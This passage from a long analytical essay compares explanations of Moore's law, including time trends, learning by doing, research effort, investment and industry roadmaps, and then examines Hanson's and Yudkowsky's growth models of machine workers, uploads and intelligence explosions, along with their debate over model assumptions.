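If effort grows steadily, the growth rate of N settles at the growth rate of R divided by β, or 0.067/0.19 ≈ 0.35, which is a doubling every two years. If progress runs ahead of this rate, chips become harder to improve and growth slows again, though only about half of the deviation disappears in ten years. If companies stopped adding researchers, transistor counts would be doubling every four years after about 15 years, whereas under a time trend they would still double every two.

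Like the learning models, this model produces a lasting exponential only if something else grows exponentially. As with Sahal's equivalence, any input that grew by 7 percent a year would give the same β, whether or not it caused the progress. Bloom and colleagues assume, without testing it, that researchers produce the growth, and then calculate how productive those researchers were.

Research effort may depend on production, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. In the transistor data, output grew faster than the price fell, so revenue rose by about 9 percent a year. That is close to the 7 percent growth in research effort, although the two series cover different years and adjust for inflation differently. If companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research, a surge in orders could fund research that makes later chips cheaper. This would produce some of the effect that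 learning by doing predicts, even if companies learned nothing from production itself.

### Are the returns on research low or high?

A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper by Bloom and colleagues finds it unsurprising that doubling chip density now takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did, since by its figures chips had become 32 million times as dense since about 1970. Output per researcher, measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year, rose about 165,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues concede that measuring ideas as percentage improvements is "just a convenient definition", and that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Their measure is nonetheless the right one for testing Moore's law, which describes growth at a constant percentage rate.

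Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had used the same history to ask whether exponentially more research effort yields only linear gains, as one pessimistic view holds. Moore's law is evidence against this view, at least for chips. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on researchers and factories grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips also grew exponentially and doubled in less time. The later figures from Bloom and colleagues support him, since transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Yudkowsky does not treat this as a general rule, and lists exceptions such as chess programs, where exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength.

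In Yudkowsky's view, chips get harder to improve because each advance takes more knowledge and better manufacturing. The pace of progress should therefore be "a function of the engineers" rather than of calendar time. He recalls Ray Kurzweil suggesting in 2001, in an off-the-cuff reply, that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as researchers got better at improving them, which would preserve the trend over time. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

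Yudkowsky also imagines a critic objecting that difficulty and knowledge are "made-up quantities", whereas anyone can count transistors. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this objection, because research effort is measurable. But they infer difficulty from the gap between effort and progress, which could have other causes. Yudkowsky suspects that, in many sciences, social factors reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers join. Adjusting for wages accounts for less talented recruits, but not for teams that duplicate one another's work. If duplication means that output rises only with effort to the power 0.75, for instance, productivity fell about 9-fold instead of 18-fold.

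Research cost Intel about 17 percent of its sales, so the company could have doubled its number of researchers, though with difficulty, to try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Because it did not, Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected most of its gains to come from discoveries that build on one another and so have to happen in order. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting to use discoveries made elsewhere. Intel may simply have doubted that faster progress would be profitable, since competitors could copy much of it.

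If discoveries do have to happen in order, elapsed time affects progress, because extra money can speed up a sequence of experiments only so much. This is a better defence of the time trend than the smoothness of the curve, but the time that matters is the time researchers spend working, which is the variable in Yudkowsky's 2008 model. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to contribute much to the growth of self-improving AI, because he thought better software and access to more of the existing hardware would bring faster gains than waiting for new chip factories.

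### Progress without more patents

The best evidence for the time trend is that performance improved roughly exponentially in all 28 fields in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, including those where patent numbers did not grow exponentially. In nine of the fields, a power law based on patents explained less than half of the variation. An earlier version of the paper concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in a single factory.

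*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* takes this as a sign that Moore's law is "fundamental over the long-term" and independent of effort. It also cites evidence that patent counts correlate with research spending, which would make them a reasonable measure of effort.

However, the correlation may not be stable over time. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Zvi Griliches's work on the decline in patents per dollar of research spending. If each patent takes more and more research, spending can grow exponentially while patent numbers do not. A field can also benefit from research done elsewhere without gaining patents of its own, as when new materials developed for one product improve another. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* acknowledges that the time trend includes the effects of science, ideas from other technologies and larger-scale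 production. The patent evidence therefore counts against a simple link between a field's own patents and its progress, but it does not show that progress would continue without research.

### Progress before production

In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly during periods without commercial production. They attribute the gains to deliberate research and development, which created new materials, changed the production process and made features smaller. Funk adds in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements.

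Wright's law cannot describe these cases if X counts only commercial production, because X stays at zero while the technology improves. The formula could be applied if X included prototypes, but learning from a few prototypes in a laboratory is very different from the practice that made Wright's aircraft workers faster. Funk and Magee therefore show that production experience is not necessary for rapid progress. This matters especially for chips because making features smaller is also how each new generation of manufacturing technology cut the cost of a transistor.

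Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved without production, so their sample cannot show how often research without production fails. They also leave open how much research and production experience each contribute once a product is on sale. The wartime evidence and the studies of individual chips suggest that production experience contributes something at that stage.

### New machines and costlier factories

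Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, ties progress to investment. Arrow thought that people soon stop learning from repeating the same task, while new machines keep giving them new problems to solve. He therefore measured experience by cumulative investment (all the machines ever built) instead of cumulative output.

In Arrow's model, the makers of machines learn from building them. Each new machine needs less labour than the one before to produce the same output, but it never improves after installation. Suppose that the labour a new machine needs falls as cumulative investment to the power −n, and that the labour force grows at rate h. In steady growth, output then grows at

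h/(1 − n)

This has the same form as the earlier result for learning and demand, h/(1 − εw), and growth again stops if h is zero. If n is 0.32 and the labour force grows by 2 percent a year, output grows by about 2.9 percent a year and output per worker by about 0.9 percent.

Arrow's model fits chips better than Wright's aircraft example does, because the largest savings have come with new generations of equipment. It also explains why old factories do not automatically catch up with new ones. But Arrow's own paper contains evidence against the strict version of his model. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour of labour rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years with almost no new investment, so some learning evidently takes place on old machines.

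The timing of the savings also cannot separate the effects of investment from those of research. A new machine may be better because its makers gained experience from building earlier ones, as Arrow assumed, or because their laboratories spent ten years developing it. In either case, chip makers' costs would fall when it arrived. This is one reason Bloom and colleagues were right to include equipment makers in their measure of research.

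Chip factories have become much more expensive. Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises by 19 percent a year. Transistors can still get cheaper if transistor density rises faster than factory cost. If density doubles every two years, a factory that costs twice as much after four years can make four times as many transistors on the same area of silicon, so the factory cost per transistor halves. If density takes four years to double, the factory cost per transistor stops falling unless the factory also processes more silicon.

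Rock's law also links production to cost without any learning by doing. A company that builds a more expensive factory has to sell more transistors to pay for it, so production rises with each new generation while the new equipment lowers the cost per transistor.

However, higher investment does not guarantee faster progress. Intel's processing costs rose steeply after 2002, yet its cost per transistor fell more slowly than the long-run trend. Like research effort, investment seems both to drive progress and to rise because progress becomes harder to sustain.

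### A timetable that helped to fulfil itself

A new generation of chips needs many new products at once, including light sources, lenses, chemicals and inspection tools, from different companies. A lens maker may have nobody to sell to if it finishes two years early, and may lose its customers if it finishes two years late. Each company therefore needs to know when the others will be ready. A shared forecast gives them a date to aim for, and if they all believe it, they have good reason to make it come true.

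Flamm describes how chip makers, their suppliers and their customers used Moore's prediction to coordinate their work, first informally and then formally through an industry roadmap. The roadmap listed the technical requirements for future generations of chips and when companies would need to meet them. It began as an American project in the early 1990s and became international at the end of the decade.

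Planning could be another explanation for the coincidence in the research data. If companies fix the date of the next generation and then hire as many people as they need to meet it, the pace will stay constant and research effort will rise or fall with the difficulty. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the industry's expectations. He thinks this is testable, since somebody at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he did not know of any easily accessible data that would settle it.

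The shift to a two-year cycle in the 1990s supports the planning explanation, because it came as the industry adopted its roadmap. But planning cannot explain how the trend began. The transistor counts that Moore plotted in 1965 predated his forecast, so nobody could have been trying to fulfil it. A timetable also cannot make a difficult technology work, as the failed move to larger wafers and Intel's delays after 2014 showed. Coordinated timetables are also unlikely to account for exponential progress in all 28 fields with performance data. Roadmaps probably made progress in chips smoother and at times faster, while research and investment determined whether companies could meet the dates.

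### Observations that would favour each explanation

The explanations predict different things when production, research, investment and the timetable stop moving together.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Time trend | The pace holds through a long slump in production, research and factory building. |
| Learning by doing | After a surge in orders that companies did not expect, costs fall faster even in factories with no new equipment, designs or research. |
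| Research | Progress slows after research effort stops growing, even though production and investment keep rising. |
| Investment | Chip-making equipment improves faster during a boom in factory building, even though research effort has not risen. |
| Planning | The pace changes soon after the industry changes its timetable, without an earlier change in research effort, or companies that are ready early wait for the agreed date. |

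Any such test would need many years of data, because research can take a decade or more to reach a factory. If companies cut their research budgets, the next few generations of chips would still benefit from work already done, so progress would look like a time trend for a while.

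## What happens in each model when machines do the work?

Throughout the history of computing, people have designed the chips, run the factories and bought the products, and they have all thought at about the same speed. If machines could replace these people, the number and speed of the workers would depend on the price of computers. Hanson and Yudkowsky each built a small model of this. In Hanson's main version, the economy grows ten times as fast while computers keep getting cheaper at the old rate. In Yudkowsky's, progress in computers speeds up so much that the equation's solution reaches infinity in a little over two years.

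### Machine workers with a fixed price trend

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), takes a standard model of economic growth and adds computers to it. Total output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Y is what the economy produces in a year, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input, so 1 percent more labour raises output by α percent. They are also roughly the shares of output that go to each input. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Because these add up to only 0.77, doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent.

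Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to do human jobs. These machines could be artificial intelligence or uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of human minds. Ordinary computers make people more productive, while machine workers replace them. Both kinds of machine have the same price, P, which halves every two years whatever happens in the rest of the economy. This is the generalised Moore's law with m = 0.347.

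A firm hires a machine only if it costs less per year than a person. With an interest rate I, the yearly cost of owning one is

(I + m)·P

because the owner gives up interest on the money and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. At 10 percent interest, a machine priced at $100,000 would cost about $45,000 a year. While that is more than the wage, firms buy no machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once it falls to the level of the wage, firms buy machines until the two costs are equal. From then on wages fall with the price of computers, halving every two years.

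The growth rate follows from adding up the contributions of the inputs. Let G be the growth rate of output, a that of general technology and n that of the human population. In steady growth, firms spend a constant share of output on each kind of capital. Other capital therefore grows at G, and computers grow at G + m, because each dollar buys more of them every year. So

G = a + αn + βG + γ(G + m)

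which gives

G = (a + αn + γm)/(1 − β − γ)

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and population grows by 1.5 percent, the top of the fraction is 0.0207 and the bottom is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years.

If machines can do every job, labour becomes one more use for computers, and its share of 0.25 moves from α to γ. The growth rate is then (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. Most of the tenfold increase in the growth rate comes from the numerator, which rises fivefold because the falling price of computers now affects 27 percent of output instead of 2 percent. The denominator falls by about half because the economy can now add workers by investing, just as it could already add factories.

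The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so output per worker falls. People can still get richer if they own a constant share of the capital. Some human jobs might survive because customers value being served by a person. If these jobs kept labour's share at 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

Hanson also considers machines taking over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years.

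The price of computers, P, halves every two years both before and after the machine workers arrive, even though the doubling time for the stock of ordinary computers falls from 21 months to ten. Hanson made the price independent of this growth so that nobody could blame the dramatic results on an unusual feature of the model.

Other assumptions also affect the 45 percent figure. Raising all three exponents by a fifth, while slowing general technology to keep the starting growth rate the same, brings the doubling time below six months. Hanson's exponents leave 23 percent of output unaccounted for. This is cautious, because natural resources are the most obvious input that investment cannot expand, and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), puts their share of output below 5 percent. But Hanson also assumes that the economy can produce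 new machines instantly and that they never wear out, which makes growth too fast. To defend such rapid growth, he cited his own 1998 projection, in which the median date for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years was about 2025. That date has passed without any such change.

The revised survey also concludes from Hanson's work that machines could eventually replace people without getting cheaper, because rising wages can make even expensive machines worth buying. But in Hanson's model, if a machine worker cost a thousand times the human wage today, the gap would close in about 18 years with computer prices halving every two years, and in about 500 years with constant prices.

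### The same economy with learning by doing

In a variation of the model, Hanson lets technology depend on experience. General technology is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power φ, and the price of computers is proportional to accumulated computer use raised to the power −ψ. The price equation is Wright's law, except that it adds up the computers in use over time instead of the units made. In steady growth both totals, accumulated use and cumulative production, grow at the same rate, so ψ can be read as the usual Wright's law exponent.

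The stock of computers grows at G + m, and so does experience with them. Wright's law therefore gives

m = ψ(G + m)

and hence

m = G·ψ/(1 − ψ)

The paper's final formula is correct, but an intermediate line leaves out the denominator, 1 − ψ, and gives m = ψG. The denominator comes from the feedback between price and demand. Without it, computer prices would fall by about 4 percent a year instead of 35 percent with the exponent Hanson uses.

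General technology improves at φG. Putting both rates into the growth formula gives

G = αn/(1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Hanson chooses φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because these values reproduce the original economy, in which output doubles every 16 years and computer prices halve every two. An exponent of 0.89 means a learning rate of about 46 percent, more than twice the average estimate for individual generations of memory chips. The exponent is close to the 0.85 fitted for transistors, but both exponents rest on the assumption that experience caused the whole fall in price.

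The table shows what happens as machines take over part of labour's share. The last two columns are for the learning version, and the denominator is the one in its growth formula.

| Labour's share | Computers' share | Doubling time with a fixed price trend | Denominator with learning | Doubling time with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 16 years | 0.088 | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 14 years | 0.006 | 13 months |
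| 0.24 | 0.03 | 14 years | −0.003 | No steady growth |
| 0 | 0.27 | 18 months | −2.2 | No steady growth |

Shifting less than 1 percent of output from people to machines makes little difference under the fixed trend, but with learning it cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Learning multiplies the computers' share in the denominator of the growth rate by 1/(1 − ψ), or about nine. Moving 0.01 of output to computers therefore lowers that denominator by 0.09, from 0.088 to just below zero. No constant growth rate then satisfies the equations, and growth keeps accelerating. Under the fixed trend, the same move lowers the denominator only from 0.48 to 0.47.

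Dividing by a number so close to zero also magnifies rounding errors. The printed exponents, 0.23 and 0.89, give a doubling time of nearly 15 months. Hanson's figure of 13 months requires more digits, about 0.2321 and 0.8894. No statistical estimate of a learning exponent is nearly that precise, so we can't use the model to predict how much automation would end steady growth.

The table also makes the effect of a small shift look more sudden than it would be, because it compares only long-run growth rates. When labour's share first falls to 0.241, computers and general technology are still improving at their old pace, so output grows by 5.0 percent a year, the same rate as under the fixed trend. Growth then rises only as experience accumulates faster. If interest rates stay constant, growth under Hanson's equations reaches about 5.3 percent after ten years and takes more than three centuries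 to get halfway to the long-run rate. At a share of 0.24, growth would accelerate forever, but just as slowly at first.

Under full automation, by contrast, growth jumps to about 45 percent at once, as it does under the fixed trend. The stock of computers starts doubling every ten months, while accumulated experience is still doubling every 21 months. The growth of experience soon begins to catch up, so prices fall faster. Learning by doing therefore makes the most difference when machines take over a large part of the work quickly.

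The effect of learning by doing depends on the learning rate. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the price of computers by 20 percent, and that the rest of the price decline and all progress in general technology follow a time trend. With Hanson's other numbers, full automation then makes output double about every nine months, twice as fast as with no learning, but the growth rate stays constant. Growth becomes explosive only if the learning rate is above about 27 percent. If general technology also depends on experience, with Hanson's exponent of 0.23, any learning in computers makes growth explosive.

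### Researchers who run on their own chips

Hanson's machine workers are cheaper than people and therefore more numerous. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, instead considers faster workers. He argues that speed and numbers are not interchangeable, because ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. He asks what would happen if the engineers who design chips were uploads running on those same chips.

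The effect of machines doing the work depends on whether Moore's law is exponential in calendar time, which Yudkowsky measures by the orbits of Mars, or in the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. We can't distinguish these using past data, because human brains have always run at the same speed, so each calendar year has given every researcher one year of thinking time. Yudkowsky prefers thinking time because we know that chips improve through the work of engineers, not the orbit of Mars.

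Let s be the speed of computers, t calendar time and y the thinking time that has passed for each researcher. With time measured in units in which speed grows by a factor of e, about 26 months if speed doubles every 18, Moore's law for human researchers is

s = exp(t)

If thinking time is what matters, the law is really s = exp(y), and it has looked like exp(t) only because y and t have been equal. For uploads they are no longer equal. An upload on a computer twice as fast gets through two years of thinking in one calendar year, so thinking time passes at the rate s:

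dy/dt = s = exp(y)

Rearranging this as exp(−y)·dy = dt and integrating gives exp(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant. So

y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t)

Both become infinite when t reaches C. Starting from human speed, C is one unit of time, or 26 months.

Yudkowsky also explains the result in steps. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The next takes 18 months of thinking, which is nine calendar months at the new speed, and the one after that takes four and a half. The full series adds up to 36 months, rather than the 26 given by the equation, because here the engineers get faster computers only at the end of each doubling, while in the equation their computers get faster continuously.

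The same method works for any pattern of progress. Suppose human engineers would get stuck in 2020 and need ten years to find the next improvement. Uploads running at 64 times human speed would also need ten years of thinking, but the delay would last only about eight weeks.

### What has to speed up with the engineers

Yudkowsky imagines that everyone on the planet is uploaded, including the people who buy the chips and invest in the factories, and that robots get faster at the same rate. The model can therefore describe learning by doing as well as research, because both lead to the same equation if production and demand also grow at a fixed rate per year of thinking time. Only a trend that depended on calendar time would be unaffected.

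If only the engineers were uploads, progress that depended on their thinking would still speed up, but progress that depended on production experience would not do so directly. Customers living at human speed would have no reason to buy more chips until the price fell.

Bloom and colleagues' data imply that each doubling of transistor counts takes about 14 percent more researchers than the last. But if the uploads' speed is proportional to the number of transistors, each doubling also doubles the research they can do in a year. If the doubling time starts at two years, the growing difficulty postpones the infinite limit only from 2.9 years to 3.6. The assumption about speed is generous because clock speeds have stalled, but Yudkowsky points out that brains are highly parallel, so uploads could use extra processors to think faster.

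*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) traces this feedback to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the AIs now run twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations would still fit into a finite time if speed grew only with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grew in proportion to that number. A minimum time for making each new generation of chips is a more serious obstacle.

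Ord proves that this kind of process can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If engineers need at least a month to make and install a new generation of chips, however fast they think, the first five doublings in Solomonoff's example take just under four years, and after that speed doubles once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth, though far faster than any progress in the history of computing. Any minimum cycle time, however short, prevents the process from reaching infinity at a finite date, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

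Yudkowsky did not expect the infinite limit to be real either, since known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. If sensors and robot arms were the slowest part of research, he said, their rate of improvement should go in the equation instead. He wrote that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". The model leaves out that people would make more uploads as computers got cheaper and, more importantly in his view, would try to make the uploads more intelligent. He used the model to show how much a growth curve changes when each improvement also speeds up work on the next.

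### Would faster computers have helped Intel?

People objected that this feedback already existed, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky replied that using computers is different from running on them. He imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, or that somebody gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they couldn't copy them. He guessed that Moore's law would hardly change, with the doubling time going from 18 months to 19 in the first case or 17 in the second. But if the engineers themselves ran on computers, chips six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast.

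He invited people from Intel to correct him, and Jed Harris, who had worked there for a time in process engineering, did. Harris thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. Engineers had to simulate the physics of a chip to find the circuits that limited its speed, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Many slower computers could not easily replace a fast one, because software that divides its work among processors is hard to write and even harder to change.

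Harris estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could have gone through its design cycle hundreds of times faster. He assumed that faster computers would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, because it required physical experiments, many of which would take just as long. Since the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would have had many more designs to choose from but not necessarily more transistors on each chip.

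Yudkowsky's guess was therefore probably wrong about chip design, but it may have been nearly right about the number of components on a chip. Harris's answer also creates a difficulty for the upload model, because if physical experiments set the pace of manufacturing, faster thinking alone would not produce new generations of chips much sooner. The model therefore depends heavily on Yudkowsky's assumption that the robots and sensors speed up too.

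### Hanson's objections

In the comments on the post, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. In his own learning model, for example, the economy grows at a steady 4.3 percent despite the feedback, as long as people do nearly all the work.

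Hanson developed this point in *What Core Argument?* (2008), arguing that growth runs away only if the feedback is much stronger than the effects that weaken it, such as diminishing returns. He cited Harris's comments as evidence that Yudkowsky had misjudged how chip development works. Hanson's requirement is reasonable, but chip development may meet it if uploads do the research, because the growing difficulty of improving chips is small compared with the gain in research speed. The physical steps in making a chip are a stronger reason to expect the feedback to weaken.

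He also objects, in comments on Yudkowsky's *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), that a model in which only speed matters "misses an awful lot", because research labs such as Intel accept workers who put in fewer hours a week if they are cheaper or more experienced. This shows that labs weigh speed against wages and experience. But working hours vary by a factor of perhaps two, so they are little guide to what a lab would pay for an engineer who thinks 64 times as fast.

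Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model treats machine workers as sealed boxes that behave like people but cost less. Labour in the production function is a single total, so one worker at double speed counts the same as two workers at normal speed. In the version with a fixed price trend, neither arrangement would make computers improve any sooner. Hanson replied that he had used learning by doing to make Moore's law endogenous. That is true of the variation, but the 45 percent growth rate comes from the version in which progress depends only on time. The two also argued about whose assumptions economists had tested more thoroughly.

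### One equation for both models

The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey includes a model of learning by doing inspired by Hanson's. It drops the separate price of computers and lets all capital improve with experience:

Y = (A·K)^f·L^(1−f)

dA/dt = θ·A^η·Y^λ

Here f is the fraction of tasks that machines do, A is now the productivity of capital, and θ is a constant. The exponent η measures how existing technology affects further progress, and λ measures how much current production adds to it. Wright's law is the special case in which λ is 1 and η is 1 − 1/w, where w is the usual experience exponent. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output and its productivity grows at w times that rate, so

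G = n·(1 − f)/(1 − f(1 + w))

As in Hanson's formula, the denominator shrinks as machines do more of the tasks. With a learning rate of 20 percent (w = 0.32) and a labour force growing by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.2 percent a year if machines do a third of the tasks, by 4 percent if they do 70 percent, and by 25 percent if they do 75 percent. Steady growth is no longer possible once machines do about 76 percent of the tasks, or 54 percent if w is 0.85, the exponent for transistors.

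Hanson's economy reaches this point after a much smaller change because its starting values are already close to it. Both models have a threshold that depends on the learning exponent and on how much of the work machines do, so learning by doing does not by itself mean that a little automation produces an explosion.

Trammell and Korinek call growth a Type I explosion if its rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, and a Type II explosion if output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their learning model gives a Type I explosion exactly at the threshold and a Type II explosion above it.

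Yudkowsky's model fits the same framework if research takes the place of production. Differentiating s = exp(y) with respect to calendar time gives exp(y)·dy/dt, and both factors equal s, so

ds/dt = s²

This is technological progress with η = 2 and a constant number of researchers. The survey also uses this case as its example of a Type II explosion. One factor of s gives ordinary exponential progress, and the other comes from the researchers' speed.

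Trammell and Korinek infer that η has been below 1 in the past, because the number of researchers grew for a long time while technological progress did not accelerate. That does not rule out Yudkowsky's result, since past researchers did not run on the technology they were improving. The figures for chips imply an η of about 0.81 for human researchers. Running the researchers on the chips they improve would raise η by 1, to about 1.81, and any η above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. For the economy as a whole, the survey cites an estimate of about −2. If chips were that hard to improve, running the researchers on them would raise η only to about −1, and progress would still slow down.

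## Which model makes fewer extra assumptions, and how should they be counted?

The time trend needs the fewest assumptions for extrapolating chip prices. It also needs the fewest for predicting a world in which machines do the research, but only because it assumes that this change has no effect. Hanson and Yudkowsky had no data on such a world in 2008, so they argued about which model required people to accept less without evidence.

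### Theories tested close to home

Theories about the distant future are easy to invent and hard to check, so Hanson wanted to use only those that had already worked on familiar problems. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson (2008) wrote that if someone proposed a new kind of matter to explain the voids in the distant universe, physicists would first look for it nearby or try to make some.

Yudkowsky asked how an observer following this rule would have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that the observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. So although his rule helps forecasters avoid bad theories, those who follow it can miss an unprecedented change.

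Hanson trusted models of economic growth that hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with data and with one another. He called learning by doing the simplest standard model of endogenous growth. Yudkowsky replied, "How many new assumptions, exactly, are fatal?" He asked how many terms one could add to an old equation before it stopped counting as vetted, and suspected that the rule was used to rule out only models with unwelcome conclusions. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, he suggested counting the additional quantities and laws that each model introduces. He thought his own model would do at least as well as Hanson's by that measure.

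Hanson said that vetting was a matter of degree, and that confidence in an idea should fall, with no cut-off, as the case where people wanted to use it grew more distant from the cases where they had tested it. This is sensible, but it cannot settle a dispute unless somebody scores both models. When the two looked for a referee, Yudkowsky suggested the economist James Miller, and Hanson preferred his colleague Garrett Jones, who had already read and liked Hanson's paper. Yudkowsky also doubted that economists were qualified to judge models of other kinds of worker, because all their experience was with humans.

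Hanson later criticized discussions of AI risk mainly for relying on unvetted ideas. His essay *Vet Abstractions* recommends collecting examples and testing abstract claims against them. Learning by doing has a mixed record by that standard. Researchers have fitted it to many products, but most of those fits cannot distinguish it from a time trend, and the best causal evidence comes from wartime factories making fixed designs. Nobody has tested it in an economy with machine workers, so a model that applies it there can be new as a whole even if its parts are familiar.

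### Is a faster worker the same as more workers?

Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's choice of variable. The simplest economic models have a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Hanson said that a model that includes only speed implicitly holds the rest constant. If a model has just one number for a whole sector, that number should describe all of it.

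Yudkowsky replied that adding people does not always speed up work. With chips a hundred times as fast, a laboratory could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or do some of each. It would choose whichever option produced the fastest progress, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speeding up time a hundredfold.

The disagreement can be reduced to one number, the exponent relating research output to the number of researchers. Suppose that output is proportional to researchers' speed but rises only with the 0.75 power of their number, because teams duplicate one another's work. A hundred times as many researchers would then produce about 32 times as much, while the same researchers working a hundred times as fast would produce a hundred times as much. In a model that combines number and speed into a single quantity of labour, both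 changes have the same effect. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in the research sector, which would add one parameter to his own. Yudkowsky's minimum gain also depends on the assumption that laboratory equipment speeds up along with the researchers.

Yudkowsky's published model adds fewer assumptions to its starting point than Hanson's does. Hanson starts with a standard growth model and adds ordinary computers, machine workers and the price of both, plus a rule for how that price falls. Yudkowsky starts with Moore's law and adds thinking time, plus a rule for how fast it passes. But the count depends on what each modeller was allowed to start with, and the two starting points differ. Hanson's model also predicts output and wages, while Yudkowsky's predicts only the speed of computers.

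The number of assumptions is also a poor guide to how much each one matters. Hanson's main version treats progress as exogenous and includes learning by doing only as a variation, which replaces two rates of progress with two learning exponents. The variation has the same number of parameters, but it can turn steady growth into an explosion. Hanson also assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, and explained that he did so to avoid faster-than-exponential growth. That is a standard simplification, but it partly decides the question he and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

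### The count for four models

The table compares four models of the price of computing. The time trend is the generalised Moore's law, and the experience curve is Wright's law. The third model adds the demand equation to the experience curve. The fourth, the research-time trend, is P = B·exp(−my), where y is the thinking time each researcher has had. It assumes that an upload's speed doubles whenever the price of computing halves. The count leaves out the size of the random errors, which every model needs.

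The "changed world" is Yudkowsky's, in which uploads do the research, make the chips and buy them.

| Job | Model | Free parameters | Variables besides price and date | Laws | Silently held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe past prices | Time trend | 2 (B, m) | None | 1 | The combined yearly effect of all causes |
| | Experience curve | 2 (B, w) | Cumulative production | 1 | The value of experience across generations of chips |
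| | Experience curve with demand | 5 (B, w, D, h, ε) | Cumulative production | 2 | The same, and buyers' habits |
| | Research-time trend | 2 (B, m) | Thinking time | 2 | The yield of a year's thinking |
| Extrapolate | Time trend | 2 | None | 1 | The yearly rate of progress |
| | Experience curve | 3 (adds g) | Cumulative production | 2 | The exponent and the growth of production |
| | Experience curve with demand | 5 | Cumulative production | 2 | The exponent, the elasticity and outside growth in demand |
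| | Research-time trend | 2 | Thinking time | 2 | The yield of a year's thinking, and researchers' speed |
| Predict the changed world | Time trend | 2 | None | 1 | Everything that uploads might change |
| | Experience curve | 2, plus a full forecast of production | Cumulative production | 1 | The exponent |
| | Experience curve with demand | 6 (adds uploads' starting speed) | Cumulative production, thinking time | 3 | Buying habits and learning per unit, for uploads as for people |
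| | Research-time trend | 3 (adds uploads' starting speed) | Thinking time | 2 | The number and intelligence of researchers, the relative speed of robots, the absence of physical limits |

The time trend and the experience curve use the same number of parameters to describe past prices, but the experience curve also needs production figures, some of which researchers have had to estimate. The research-time trend fits exactly as well as the time trend, so its extra variable and law don't improve the description.

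The version with demand has the most parameters, five, but it also explains production. It would be fairer to compare it with two separate trends, one for price and one for production, which together need four parameters. The fifth parameter is hard to estimate from steady growth. For example, if learning caused the whole fall in transistor prices, a demand elasticity of 0.5 with outside demand growing at 0.33 a year fits the data as well as an elasticity of 1 with outside demand growing at 0.08 a year.

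Extrapolation favours the time trend more clearly, because the experience curve now needs a forecast of production.

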